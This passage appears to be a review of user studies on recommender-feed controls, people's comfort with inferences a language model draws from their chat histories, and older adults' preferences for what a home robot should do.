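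Showing people a list of their preferences does not necessarily reassure them. Eight of the ten participants trusted the buttons-only version's interpretation of what they wanted, six trusted the middle version's, and nine trusted the fullest version's. Trust may have been lower in the middle version because it displayed people's rules but not what those rules did to the feed. A difference of two or three people is weak evidence in a study this small, but the interviews supported this explanation.

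People also stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them. One participant accidentally pressed "rarely show" on the post below the one they meant. When the unwanted post reappeared, they said they would tolerate about two more such failures before giving up. Mozilla found that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, so users there could easily reach that limit even if they pressed the right button.

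Eiband and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to find that reading explanations in everyday applications wasn't worth the effort. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users wanted explanations on request rather than by default, and worried that too much information would get in the way of the posts.

Participants in the Pilot study felt much the same. Six didn't want numerical details while reading, and five said they would open an explanation only when something looked wrong. But they liked summaries of the whole feed, such as the share of available posts their filters were hiding. An occasional summary could be especially useful to people who haven't noticed anything wrong, since they have no reason to ask for an explanation.

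### How often people use the controls

Social Media Today predicted that few people would bother with the settings in Your Algorithm, but that was an opinion. Jannach and colleagues describe more concrete evidence from a survey of Amazon customers, though it concerns a shop rather than a feed. Only about a fifth of participants knew of the page for changing their recommendations, but about two in five of those who knew had used it, so lack of awareness was a larger obstacle than unwillingness. The survey asked whether people had ever used the page, which doesn't show how often they returned to it.

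In the Pilot study, seven people expected to press the buttons constantly while reading but open the preference list only every week or two. One expected to spoil the feed with hasty reactions and then repair it through the list. Goyal and colleagues call this accumulated repair work "preference debt", and suggest that software should look for contradictory or outdated entries and let temporary ones expire. If people do behave this way, the list could be valuable even if they rarely open it, because one visit could undo weeks of careless taps.

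These are predictions people made after a short session, with an interviewer present. Their behavior during the session is better evidence, although it doesn't show how often they would return. When they had the fullest version, nine of the ten still used the buttons on posts, and only four typed a request in ordinary language. Most participants worked or studied in science or technology, and the researchers had chosen the sources for their feeds. People who assemble their own feeds, or who find software tiresome, may behave differently.

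An earlier study gave seven people more freedom to choose a subject and sources, in sessions of about an hour. Participants tended to exclude an author or keyword immediately after seeing an unwanted post, usually by clicking the name or word in the post. Some valued being able to put the controls away afterwards. All seven felt they had more influence over this feed than over those on their usual platforms, but Goyal and colleagues treat this as evidence of how the interface felt, not of its effect over time.

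The same caution applies to longer trials that rely on questionnaires. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a seven-day study of a feed filter, with a question about whether people had "effective and direct means" of correcting a post that the filter had misclassified. People can say whether the button was easy to find and felt worth using. But they can't see most of the posts the filter removes, so checking whether it stopped making the mistake requires a record of its decisions before and after the correction.

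In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, people also reported more awareness of the algorithm and more trust when they could directly observe and influence recommendations. These reports are evidence about the interface, not the feed.

Asking people about errors can be difficult. Eiband and colleagues expected questions about algorithms to get few useful answers because most people don't use the term, so they collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. They extracted the problems from the negative reviews and described them to 286 people as short scenarios. They concluded that designers should give people control and explain particular results rather than the process behind them. This fits the preference in the Pilot study for explanations that help with a visible problem.

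### Inferences people would rather not see

Controls and explanations are useful only if people are willing to look at what the system has inferred. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to look at conclusions a language model could draw from their own conversations. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email might reveal something about a person's health and relationship with their manager.

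Participants uploaded their chat histories to a research tool and explored its inferences. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They picked half for standing out, and the software picked the rest from those it classified as most sensitive. The session took about 90 minutes.

Participants usually reacted with curiosity. Their average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, and they considered about 77 per cent of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

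Of the 215 inferences people rated, 22 inaccurate ones and 15 accurate ones made them uncomfortable. The tool deliberately included sensitive inferences, so an ordinary profile would probably contain a smaller share of both kinds.

Some errors arose because the tool treated a task as a fact about the person. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool used a detail from it to describe the applicant. Another complained that the tool had treated a single request as a lasting habit. She wanted to reply directly to the inference to say it was wrong.

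The accurate inferences that caused discomfort concerned subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research. Some people were content for the system to keep such information but wanted to limit who could use it. Their average comfort with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for use by advertisers and 2.34 for use by outside tools that act on a person's behalf.

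Someone might delete "fertility treatment" from a feed's list of interests because it is wrong, or because it is right and they don't want a colleague to see it. If they still want the videos, a recommender that treats the deletion as a lack of interest will withhold them. Separate options for "this is wrong" and "keep this private" would avoid the mistake.

### The cost of showing an inference

A system can use an inference whether or not it displays it, so hiding the inference gives the person little protection from the company. But displaying it can also cause harm. For one participant, an inference about persevering under the strain of caregiving and coursework brought back painful memories. A partner or colleague who glances at a profile on the screen can also learn about the person's worries. A home robot that states its inferences aloud offers even less privacy, because anyone in the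 room can hear them.

Monteiro and colleagues took precautions that a settings page usually lacks. Participants could stop sharing their screens before looking at any inferences, and the researchers collected only the inferences that participants chose to share. The tool also linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants used these messages to decide what to correct or restrict, but displaying the messages may expose more than the inference does.

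People were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they found them surprising. Their average comfort rating was 1.74 for surprising intrusive inferences, compared with 3.17 for unsurprising ones. A warning before a sensitive part of the profile might therefore help, though the study did not test one.

A reasonable compromise would be to show inferences about ordinary interests by default and those about health or relationships only when the person asks. People were more comfortable with the AI company using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11). However, fewer people would check the hidden inferences, and a mistake about someone's health may matter much more than one about cooking.

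The study did not use ChatGPT's own profile of anyone, and participants' reactions did not change how ChatGPT behaved. It shows that people have reasons to correct or restrict an inference once they see it, but not whether they would return to a settings page to do so.

### What older adults want from a home robot

The inferences a household robot must make can be just as personal, because they concern what someone wants to keep doing for themselves. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85. They described 74 to 85 household tasks to each person, such as pouring oil into a pan. For each task, the person said whether the robot should do it immediately, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone.

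The five agreed only a little more than chance would produce. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes give the same answer by accident:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average across pairs of participants was 0.23. For example, if two people would agree on 40 per cent of tasks by chance, a kappa of 0.23 means they agreed on about 54 per cent.

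Their reasons differed too. One person was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because they trusted it to follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and preferred to do it themselves. Preferences could also depend on circumstances. One participant wanted the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only remind them to do it at weekends, when they had time to enjoy it.

A factory setting cannot satisfy all of these people, and writing their own rules would be hard work. Patel and Chernova calculated that people would need an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios. Their program instead learns from people's answers and the reasons behind them. If someone doesn't want the robot to cook pasta because they are particular about food, the program can infer that they may not want the robot to cook an omelette either.

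After learning from 40 of a person's answers, the program predicted the right response to new tasks 71 per cent of the time. Without training on people's reasons, its accuracy fell to 64 per cent. When its prediction was right, the reason it gave matched one of the person's own reasons in 74 per cent of cases. A robot can therefore do the right thing for the wrong reason, and a person who sees only its behaviour would see nothing to correct. The researchers compared the program's explanations with the interview answers but did not test whether people could use them to make corrections.

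The interviews included only five people, too few to represent older adults in general, and asked about imagined situations, so answers might change once people had used a real robot. Someone who refuses to let a robot use the stove may agree to it after watching one cook safely for a month, and someone who welcomes help with the laundry may change their mind if the robot gets in the way around a cramped closet.
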